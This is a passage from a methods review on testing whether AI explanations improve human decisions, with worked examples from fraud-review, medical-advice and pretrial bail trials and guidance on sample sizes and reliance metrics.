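Their proposed reason is that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its output, but can make a decision without reading it. A smaller follow-up, in which 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, fits this account. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation task, perhaps because having to talk made them pay more attention to the explanations. Piloting a study with think-aloud sessions could therefore overstate how much attention participants will pay to explanations when they work silently, although the sample was tiny and consisted mainly of graduate students.

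### Simulated users

A program can also replace the participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model on the same information a participant would see, including the explanation, and have it predict the right answer. If the model does much better with one explanation than with another, the first explanation contains more usable information about the answer.

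They compared these simulated users with online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. One task was to judge whether a model's output would rise if a particular input increased.

| Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP, another attribution method | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects of each input | 63.5% | 45.7% |
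| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The simulation correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that helped. In a second task, detecting whether a model's training data contained a particular fault, SHAP and the additive model did better than LIME for both simulated users and people. But the simulation predicted people's accuracy poorly, and Chen and colleagues advise against relying on small differences between simulated scores. They intend the method for choosing which explanations to test in a human study.

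Their successes all came from questions about a model's behavior or training. Explanations for decisions about the world are harder to screen this way, because the closer a simulated user comes to being an ideal reasoner, the less any explanation can help it, even if the explanation would help a person. Such a simulation will tend to show no difference between explanations. To show one, it has to include human limits, as in Shu and colleagues' simulator, which learned from people's actual decisions.

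Language models can also simulate users in conversation, which looks more realistic. In a randomized study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether these simulations predict what real people do. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

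On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The models' scores on medical benchmarks did not predict these failures, and neither did conversations with simulated patients. A benchmark question supplies the relevant facts, but a person has to know which symptoms to mention and then use the reply.

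All three models are much less capable than current ones, which may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap could well be a different size now. The study also tested advice in general, not explanations. But it is direct evidence against two common shortcuts, and the 60-point gap in naming conditions is too large to be explained by chance.

### Simplified tasks and realistic ones

Lay people are cheaper to test than professionals, and testing them sometimes gives the same result. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, who were right 76.7% of the time when they saw the three most similar training pictures and 68.0% with GradCAM. Lay participants had also done better with the training pictures, at 76.1% versus 72.6%. With five or six researchers in each group, this is only weak support for using lay people.

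Changing the task mattered more. Similar pictures were the best explanation for everyday objects, but for dog breeds they reduced people's accuracy to 57.2%, from 61.7% with the confidence score alone. Most lay people know what a kettle looks like but can't tell two similar breeds apart, so they may take a picture of the wrong breed as confirmation that the AI is right. An evaluator who tested only everyday objects would have recommended the wrong explanation for dog breeds.

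Two studies of online fraud show that even professionals working with real data can be doing a simplified task. In both, the same three analysts reviewed transactions that a retailer's deployed model had found hard to classify. They saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's fraud score, and then the data and score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a third attribution method. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, let the analysts only approve or decline, and scored them by accuracy.

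Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, changed these conditions to match the analysts' job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and raised the number of transactions from 200 or 300 per condition to 500. They also scored decisions by the share of possible revenue that would be lost to mistakes. They estimated that approving a fraudulent transaction costs three times its value and blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value.

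| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
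| With random features as the "explanation" | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |

In the first study, the fraud score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In the second study, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not measurably improve on the score alone, and it slowed the analysts down. Randomly chosen features did about as well as real explanations.

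Whether the analysts appear worth keeping depends on whether their decisions are scored by accuracy or by revenue. With 15% fraud, approving every transaction would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. But when scored by revenue, the same policy would lose about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate transactions had the same average value, which is worse than the analysts did in any condition.

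The analysts' opinions were again a poor guide to how well they decided. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest revenue loss in the table (the difference was not statistically significant). They rated the random explanations much lower, but their decisions with them were no worse.

Amarasinghe and colleagues made all the changes at once, so it isn't clear which ones reversed the conclusion. With only three analysts, they couldn't assign different people to different conditions, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement between the first stage and the second.

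In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) later ran simulated users on the same transactions. Like the analysts, the simulated users did not do detectably better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues count this as initial support for simulation. The support is weak because a simulated user with the full transaction data has little to gain from an explanation, and both sets of results had wide margins of error. On single transactions, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

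### When a proxy is good enough

One reason to use proxies is that human studies are expensive. Chen and colleagues point out that most can test only a few explanation methods, which researchers often choose because they are popular. With a proxy, researchers can screen dozens of methods and settings in a day. They can also keep an untested explanation away from real patients until there is some reason to expect it to help. Sometimes the proxy measures exactly what the evaluator wants to know. For example, an auditor checking whether a lending model uses applicants' postal codes should care about faithfulness itself.

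Proxies are safer for ruling out explanation methods than for approving them. Wrongly rejecting one of 20 methods loses the evaluator one option, but wrongly approving the method that goes into use harms every later decision made with it.

For that final choice, an evaluator can estimate the value of the information a trial would provide. Suppose a proxy favors explanation A over explanation B, but there is a 30% chance that B is better and would produce one more correct decision in every 100. If the organization will make 100,000 decisions and each mistake costs $200, relying on the proxy loses 0.3 × 1,000 × $200 = $60,000 on average. A trial that would reliably identify the better explanation is worth running if it costs less than that. If the chance of a wrong choice is only 5%, the expected loss is $10,000, and the proxy is probably good enough.

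A proxy is therefore worth using when the expected loss from its mistakes is smaller than the cost of a trial. The hard part is estimating how often the proxy is wrong. That estimate should come from earlier studies that measured both the proxy and people's decisions, with similar users, a similar task, a realistic mix of cases and the same payoffs. Those studies also need to include cases where the model was wrong, because Buçinca and colleagues found a difference in those cases that their simulation task missed. Without such studies, the evaluator has little basis for putting the chance of a wrong choice much below 50%. The trial also has to be large enough to detect the difference in question. A trial with three analysts reviewing 500 transactions per condition could not reliably detect one extra correct decision in 100.

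## Designing the experiment

The simplest trial randomly assigns people to see a prediction with or without its explanation, which is enough to estimate the explanation's behavioral value. Researchers need more groups to tell whether the explanation's content made the difference, whether the model helped at all, and whether the model would have done better without the people.

### Comparison groups

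| Group | What it is for | What nobody can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Measuring the effect of the advice as a whole | That people decide better with the AI than without it |
| Prediction only | Separating the explanation from the prediction | That the explanation helped |
| Prediction with explanation | Testing the explanation itself | Anything about the explanation |
| Prediction with a meaningless explanation | Separating the explanation's content from its mere presence | That people used what the explanation told them |
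| Prediction with an explanation written by a person | Estimating what a better explanation could achieve | Whether a failure lies with the method or with the task |
| Model alone | Checking whether the people add anything | That the team is better than automation |

The model-alone group takes the least work, since the evaluator only has to run the model on the cases the participants saw. Without this group, the gain on fake hotel reviews would have looked like a success, although the model alone did better than people with its help.

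The prediction-only group has to match the explanation group in everything except the explanation. If only the explanation group sees how confident the model is, any benefit of the confidence score will look like a benefit of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed confidence to every group that received advice. Most models can produce such a score, so an explanation ought to help people more than the score alone does.

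An experiment can include a condition with meaningless explanations to control for the effects of appearance and expectation. In two of the experiments described above, random highlights and random features did about as well as real explanations. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) cites evidence that a sham AI system can change people's decisions as well as their impressions of how well they did. Comparing a sham AI to no AI measures the effect of expectation, while comparing a real explanation to a sham one measures the effect of its content. The sham has to be believable, or participants will ignore it.

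To test human-written explanations, Bansal and colleagues replaced the model's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers picked as the most convincing for each possible answer. Accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that poor highlights were not the main obstacle. But the researcher had to supply a phrase supporting the model's answer even when it was wrong, and someone free to disagree with the model might have helped more.

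Few evaluators have the resources to run all of these groups. An evaluator needs the person-alone group to decide whether to buy the model, but not to choose between two explanation methods for a model already in use.

### Choosing the conditions

Participants can either answer first and revise after seeing the model's advice, or see the advice from the start. Answering first gives the evaluator an unaided decision on every case and shows which answers the advice changed. It also makes people think about the case and commit to an answer, whereas a physician whose screen already shows a warning may never form an independent opinion. The order should match the way people will use the model. If that hasn't been decided, the evaluator can assign the order at random and compare the results.

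Crowd workers make large samples affordable. Bansal and colleagues paid an average of $3.35 for 50 judgments of reviews, which took about 13 minutes. Their tasks needed no specialist knowledge, yet only 35% of the people who tried the version with law-school admission questions passed the screening and finished. Screening removes careless participants but also narrows the population that the results describe. For decisions that depend on professional knowledge, a smaller trial with experts is usually more useful, because crowd workers can't use an explanation they lack the background to judge.

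The share of wrong advice is harder to choose. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases, a participant who judges 50 will see only two or three errors, too few to show how well that person catches them. Raising the error rate provides more errors to measure but can reverse the result. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 92% to 94% when the model is right and lowers it from 50% to 42% when the model is wrong. The explanation then reduces overall accuracy by 1 point in a sample with 30% wrong advice, but increases it by 1.5 points at the natural rate of 5%.

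The evaluator can report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, then weight them by the AI's natural error rate. This assumes that people treat advice the same way whether errors are common or rare, which is doubtful, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. A better compromise is to raise the error rate in one trial and check the main result in a second trial at the natural rate.

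Incentives should reward the decisions the evaluator will count as good. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct answer on the reviews, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for above 95%. The model was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, paid everyone $4 regardless of accuracy, so participants who wanted to finish quickly had no financial reason to read the explanations.

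Time limits should also be realistic. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast bedside decisions, which allow only moments to take in an explanation, with scientific work, where someone may study one for hours. An explanation that helps people who have a minute per case may not help those who have ten seconds. Even without a limit, the evaluator should record how long people take, because a small gain in accuracy may not justify much slower decisions.

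Bansal and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right, as did Alufaisan and colleagues. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such feedback helps people judge their own accuracy and the AI's, and that disappointing results for human-AI teams may partly reflect how researchers study them. This is a good reason to let participants practice with feedback, but many professionals learn the outcome of a decision months later or never, so a trial with instant feedback may overstate how well they would do. If real users will get no feedback, the evaluator can give it during training and withhold it in the trial.

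A single session also can't show whether an effect lasts. After a large Texas county introduced a risk assessment for people awaiting trial, releases without a money payment rose 6.5% and detention fell 8.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months. Months of use can also reveal benefits that a short session misses, if people gradually learn where the model fails.

### Finding the correct answer

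All of these comparisons need a ground truth, which is hard to get for many important decisions. One solution is a panel of experts, like the five who graded the sepsis treatments, but experts disagree. If three prefer one treatment and two prefer another, majority scoring counts a participant who sides with the two as wrong, even though the choice may be defensible.

Bansal and colleagues avoided disputed cases by using only unambiguous reviews. This makes scoring fair but removes the cases on which people may most want help. The evaluator could instead keep the disputed cases and give each answer credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. The evaluator should also score each expert against the rest of the panel. If a typical member agrees with the others on 85% of cases, the evaluator can't distinguish a team that scores 85% from a good expert. Panel members should not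 see the model's answers, because the answers could sway them as they sway participants.

Scoring decisions against actual outcomes avoids the need for a panel, but the outcomes may arrive late. A more serious difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, arises when the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. A detained defendant has no chance to commit a new crime, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. If an evaluator scores only the released defendants, a judge who detains nearly everyone will appear to make very few mistakes.

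### A trial of pretrial risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The assessment is an algorithm that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received a printout of the assessment only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so the assignment was as good as random.

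The trial compared a judge alone with a judge who had the printout, which contained the scores, a recommendation, and the facts about age and criminal history they were based on. Those facts are a kind of explanation. The trial had no group that saw only the scores and recommendation, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of having a convenient summary of the person's record.

Imai and colleagues published these interim counts for 1,891 first arrests:

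| | Judge alone | Judge with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Suppose a decision counts as a mistake if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or requires bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The table shows how often the first mistake happened, but not how often the second did. Some people paid bail and went free, but their behavior on bail doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond. The error rate of the judge alone could therefore be anywhere from 22.4%, if every bail decision was necessary, to 47.6%, if none was.

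*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trial can still estimate the difference between the two groups. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a correct release or unnecessary bail, so any increase in correct releases means an equal decrease in unnecessary bail.

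With the printout, correct releases rose by 0.7 percentage points, so unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Releases followed by a crime fell by 1.1 points. Total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The counts are therefore compatible with the printout preventing 9 mistakes in every 100 cases or causing 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, found no significant effect either.

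This reasoning assumes that the printout affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, a judge told an arrestee about a high score and the warning changed how the arrestee behaved. The reasoning also assumes that printouts in some cases do not influence decisions in others. If a judge learned from the printouts and applied the lesson to cases without them, the two groups would look more alike.

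No group in the trial left the decision to the algorithm. Researchers can compute its recommendation for every case, but in 89 of the judge-alone cases the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge required bail, so nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. This range showed that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge, but not which of the two made fewer mistakes overall. When they counted only new crimes, they could conclude that the judge was better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime.

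The interim data covered about 40% of the cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* in January 2024, four years after the last case entered the trial. The printout influenced decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not. But across all scores, 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates or days in jail.

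Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second is right, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime much through bail decisions. An evaluator who measured only final outcomes could not have told whether the score was useless, judges ignored it, or the bail decision made little difference.

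The 5% figure also casts doubt on the definition of a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct if the person would commit a crime on a signature bond, but most such people would apparently do so under bail as well. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a decision by what would happen under each option, so that preventing a crime counts differently from requiring bail that would not prevent one. This requires the stronger assumption that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behavior. That assumption is more plausible in their second trial, which covered 9,855 cases in Utah, because judges there decided without a hearing, from written files that the researchers obtained.

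### How many people a trial needs

The wide margin of error in the Dane County counts is typical of trials that look for small effects. Suppose people are right 80% of the time with the prediction alone, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 83%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance (the "power") of finding one that is real. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is:

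n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,620

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much single judgments vary. The last term is the square of the difference to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

Judgments by the same person are correlated, because some people are more skilled or careful than others. If each person makes m judgments with correlation ρ between them, the evaluator has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so each group needs about 9,050 judgments, or 181 people.

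| Accuracy to detect, starting from 80% | Independent judgments per group | People per group, with 50 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 24,610 | 1,698 |
| 83% | 2,620 | 181 |
| 85% | 900 | 62 |
| 90% | 196 | 14 |

Asking each person for more judgments soon adds little information. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, 50 of them are worth about 14 independent judgments, 200 are worth about 18, and no number is worth more than 20.

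An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the spread of people's scores in a pilot or an earlier study. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, unaided participants were right on average on 82% of 50 beer reviews, with a standard deviation of 9 points, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.04. Alufaisan and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the unaided group's scores imply a correlation of about 0.02. At 0.02, the trial would need 104 people per group instead of 181, so a pilot can save a lot of money.

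Another way to reduce the number of participants is to have everyone judge half the cases with the explanation and half without. Differences in skill then cancel out, so about 100 people in total could replace the 362 in two separate groups. This calculation assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally and that seeing it on some cases doesn't change how people handle the others. The evaluator should also randomize the order, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

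### How many cases a trial needs

Participants are a sample of the people who might use a model, and the cases are a sample of those it might be used on, so different participants or cases could change the result. Radiologists address this with multi-reader, multi-case studies. Several readers interpret the same images with each method being compared, and the analysis accounts for variation among both readers and images.

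Adding people doesn't make up for having too few cases. Suppose an explanation helps on some cases and hurts on others, and its effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases. If everyone judges the same 50 cases, the choice of cases alone gives the average effect a standard error of 15/√50 = 2.1 points, however many people take part. Detecting a 3-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.07 points, which takes at least 196 cases.

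In each of Bansal and colleagues' two review tasks, everyone judged the same 50 reviews, and the model was wrong on eight. About 100 people in each group judged those eight, so the trial measured behavior on them precisely, but eight reviews are a weak basis for a general claim about how people respond to wrong advice. Alufaisan and colleagues drew a new random set of 50 cases for each participant. This spreads the result over many more cases but makes individual scores noisier, because some people get harder sets than others.

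### Why many null results are uninformative

Few researchers report such calculations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Some of their samples may still have been large enough, but a reader can't assume so when a study finds no difference.

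Alufaisan and colleagues planned their sample of 50 people per group to detect what statisticians call a medium-sized effect. Judging by the spread of scores among unaided participants in the reoffending task, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. If explanations had raised accuracy by 3 points, the trial would have had only about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. Its failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help. The paper's abstract appropriately reports only "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact.

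A null result can be informative if the margin of error is small. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people per group. Participants were right on 89% of the beer reviews when they saw the model's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. For those 50 reviews, this nearly rules out a benefit of even 1 point. Extending the conclusion to other reviews would require a larger sample of reviews.

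Evaluators should decide before the trial what the smallest worthwhile improvement is, and report the whole confidence interval afterwards. If the interval lies entirely below that improvement, the explanation is not worth adding for this purpose. If the interval includes both zero and that improvement, the trial is inconclusive. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to choose the threshold after seeing the data, and is the first item on the design checklist in *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a software framework for such studies.

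## Scoring the decisions

Most evaluators score a trial by team accuracy, which means little without a baseline. Team accuracy also weights all mistakes equally and doesn't show whether people used the advice sensibly.

### Better than the person, or better than both

The decisions of a person helped by a model can be compared with those of an unaided person or, in a harder test called complementarity, with those of whichever does better alone, the person or the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with two tasks from the experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface and an equally accurate model for both.

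| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, a study could report a 14-point gain as a success, although people would have gained another 4 points by accepting every recommendation from the model. In the bird task, people working with the model did better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model, though two tasks aren't enough to establish that.

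Teams of a person and a model often outscore people working alone but fall short of the better of the person and the model. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above unaided people but 0.23 below the better of the two. In a newer analysis limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) found teams 0.53 ahead of people alone and 0.35 behind the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in that analysis came with a score for the model alone, so most could not be used to check whether the team fell short of the better of the two.

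The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a physician to decide, the hospital needs to know whether she decides better with the model than without it. If the hospital could automate the decision, it also needs to know whether she decides better with the model than the model does alone.

### Payoffs, time and users

Suppose that with explanation A, physicians miss 4 diseases and raise 16 false alarms in every 100 cases. With explanation B, they miss 10 and raise 5 false alarms. B gives the higher accuracy, 85% against 80%. Ben-Michael and colleagues score decisions by a weighted loss instead, which counts each missed case as 1 and each false alarm as some other amount, here called w:

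loss = share of missed cases + w × share of false alarms

The loss per 100 cases is 4 + 16w with A and 10 + 5w with B, so A is better whenever w is below 6/11. Physicians should therefore get A, the explanation with the lower accuracy, if missing a disease is more than 1.83 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that it is well above 2, in which case A is better.

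The score can also include time, if the evaluator decides how to weigh it against correct decisions. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts were 1 percentage point more accurate with LIME explanations than with the fraud score alone, but took 6.4 seconds longer per transaction. Even if the gain in accuracy was real, each extra correct decision took 640 seconds, or almost 11 minutes, of an analyst's time.

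An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. If advice raises novices' accuracy by 8 points and lowers specialists' by 4, a trial with three novices for every specialist shows an average gain of 5 points, but the advice would lower accuracy at a clinic staffed by specialists. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) divided the participants in five experiments into three groups by their accuracy without AI. Advice helped all three groups. The weakest performers had the most to gain from accepting more of it, but they showed no consistent tendency to do so. An evaluator comparing such groups should sort people by their scores on cases separate from those used to measure the effect of advice, because people who scored low through bad luck will tend to improve without help.

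### First answer, advice and final answer

To see how people used the advice, the evaluator needs their answer before they saw it as well as their final answer. Suppose a physician is right on 70% of cases alone, a model is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When she is wrong and the advice is right, she switches to it 90% of the time. When she is right and the advice is wrong, she switches 20% of the time. If each case has two possible answers and she never abandons an answer that the model shares, 1,000 cases turn out like this:

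| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Label based on advice and final answer | Label based on disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 560 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 112 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 28 | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 216 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
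| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 24 | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Overreliance | Not counted |

The two labeling methods give very different rates. The first divides wrong final answers after wrong advice by all cases of wrong advice, for an overreliance rate of 88/200, or 44%. The second uses only the 140 cases in which she started out right and the advice was wrong, for a rate of 28/140, or 20%. Her underreliance rate is 24/800, or 3%, by the first method and 24/240, or 10%, by the second.

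The second method, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. The 60 cases in which both were wrong still count against team accuracy, but the advice didn't cause those mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also calculates overreliance and underreliance only from disagreements.

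Neither method has become standard. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the first and ten the second, so readers have to check the denominator before comparing two overreliance rates. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Reporting just one is risky, because anything that makes people ignore the model will reduce overreliance.

### Calculating team accuracy

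The same quantities determine team accuracy. Let pH be the person's accuracy alone and pA the model's. H is the rate at which the person takes right advice after a wrong first answer, and F is the rate at which they take wrong advice after a right one. Then:

team accuracy = pH pA + pH (1 − pA)(1 − F) + (1 − pH) pA H

The first term covers cases in which the person's initial answer and the model's advice were both right. The second covers right answers that the person kept despite wrong advice, and the third covers wrong answers that the advice corrected. For the physician above, this gives 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.216 = 88.8%, which is higher than her accuracy or the model's alone.

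Now suppose the hospital replaces the model with one that is right on 85% of cases, and she comes to accept 95% of the advice she disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong. With H = F = 0.95, team accuracy is 0.595 + 0.005 + 0.242 = 84.3% after rounding. The more accurate model has led to worse decisions only because she stopped telling good advice from bad. If she had kept her old acceptance rates (H = 0.9 and F = 0.2), the new model would have raised team accuracy to 90.9%.

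When H and F are equal, the formula simplifies to (1 − H) pH + H pA, a weighted average of the two accuracies, so a person who can't tell good advice from bad can't achieve complementarity, however much advice they accept. The team beats the model only if the person saves more cases by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. The physician saved 112 cases in 1,000 and lost 24 with the first model, but saved about 5 and lost about 13 with the second.

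Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people took right advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Her F of 0.2 with the first model is therefore typical, but her H of 0.9 is unusually high. If her H were 0.34, her accuracy would be 75.4% with the first model and 76.6% with the second, and she would do better by accepting all of either model's advice. For many people in these experiments, ignoring right advice was a larger problem than accepting wrong advice.

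The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. Berger and colleagues took cases that one person got right and the AI got wrong, and found that a second person who hadn't seen the advice was right only 47% of the time. This suggests that cases a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. If the physician and the 80% model are both wrong on 12% of cases instead of 6%, each can correct fewer of the other's mistakes, and team accuracy falls from 88.8% to 84.6% even though H and F stay the same. An evaluator with real data should count how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs instead of multiplying the two accuracies.

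### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

An agreement rate is easier to collect than H and F because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the example, the physician's final answer matches the advice in 86.4% of cases with the first model and 98.2% with the second, even though her decisions are worse with the second.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that people who agree with AI advice equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Its participants judged 12 loan applications with advice that was right on eight. Someone who followed the advice on eight applications could get all 12 correct by following it only where it was right, or just four correct by following all four pieces of wrong advice and only four of the right ones.

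In the Dane County bail trial, agreement with the algorithm rose without a clear change in the quality of decisions. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Chance would not easily explain that increase, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes.

Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of people's decisions. Of the kinds of trust that participants rated in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it, and only weakly. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher relied on the AI about a fifth of a standard deviation more. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because it was available at two in the morning. Even if trust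 predicted reliance perfectly, it would show only how much advice people take, not whether they take the right advice.

### Taking too much advice, or taking it on the wrong cases

Overreliance and underreliance rates judge each choice by its outcome, even when the person followed the best policy available, as with Model A earlier. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these rates can also lead to contradictions. A team that does worse than the model alone seems to be ignoring the model too often, yet most of the team's mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice.

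Their solution is to measure how often a person takes the model's advice when it differs from the person's own answer, and separately whether the person takes it in the right cases. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the model's in each case.

Suppose a physician and a model disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers. On 50 of them, perhaps those with clear images, the model is right 90% of the time. On the other 50, the model is right 30% of the time and the physician 70%. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the first 50 and the physician on the rest, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Always following the model would get 60 right, and always following the physician would get 40.

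The physician follows the model on 70 cases, 40 with clear images and 30 without, and gets 60 right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the model 70 times would choose all 50 clear images and 20 others, and would get 72 right. Her shortfall of 20 therefore has two parts:

- The reliance loss is 80 − 72 = 8 cases. She lost these by following the model 70 times when 50 would have been best.
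- The discrimination loss is 72 − 60 = 12 cases. She lost these by following the model on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues calculate both losses from payoffs, so the method also works when some mistakes are worse than others. They divide each loss by the gap between the ideal score and the score from always following the person or always following the model, whichever is higher. Here that gap is 20, so the losses after division are 0.4 and 0.6.

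Separating the two losses matters because they have different remedies. A general warning that the model makes mistakes might reduce a reliance loss, but a discrimination loss will shrink only if the physician learns that the model is unreliable on unclear images.

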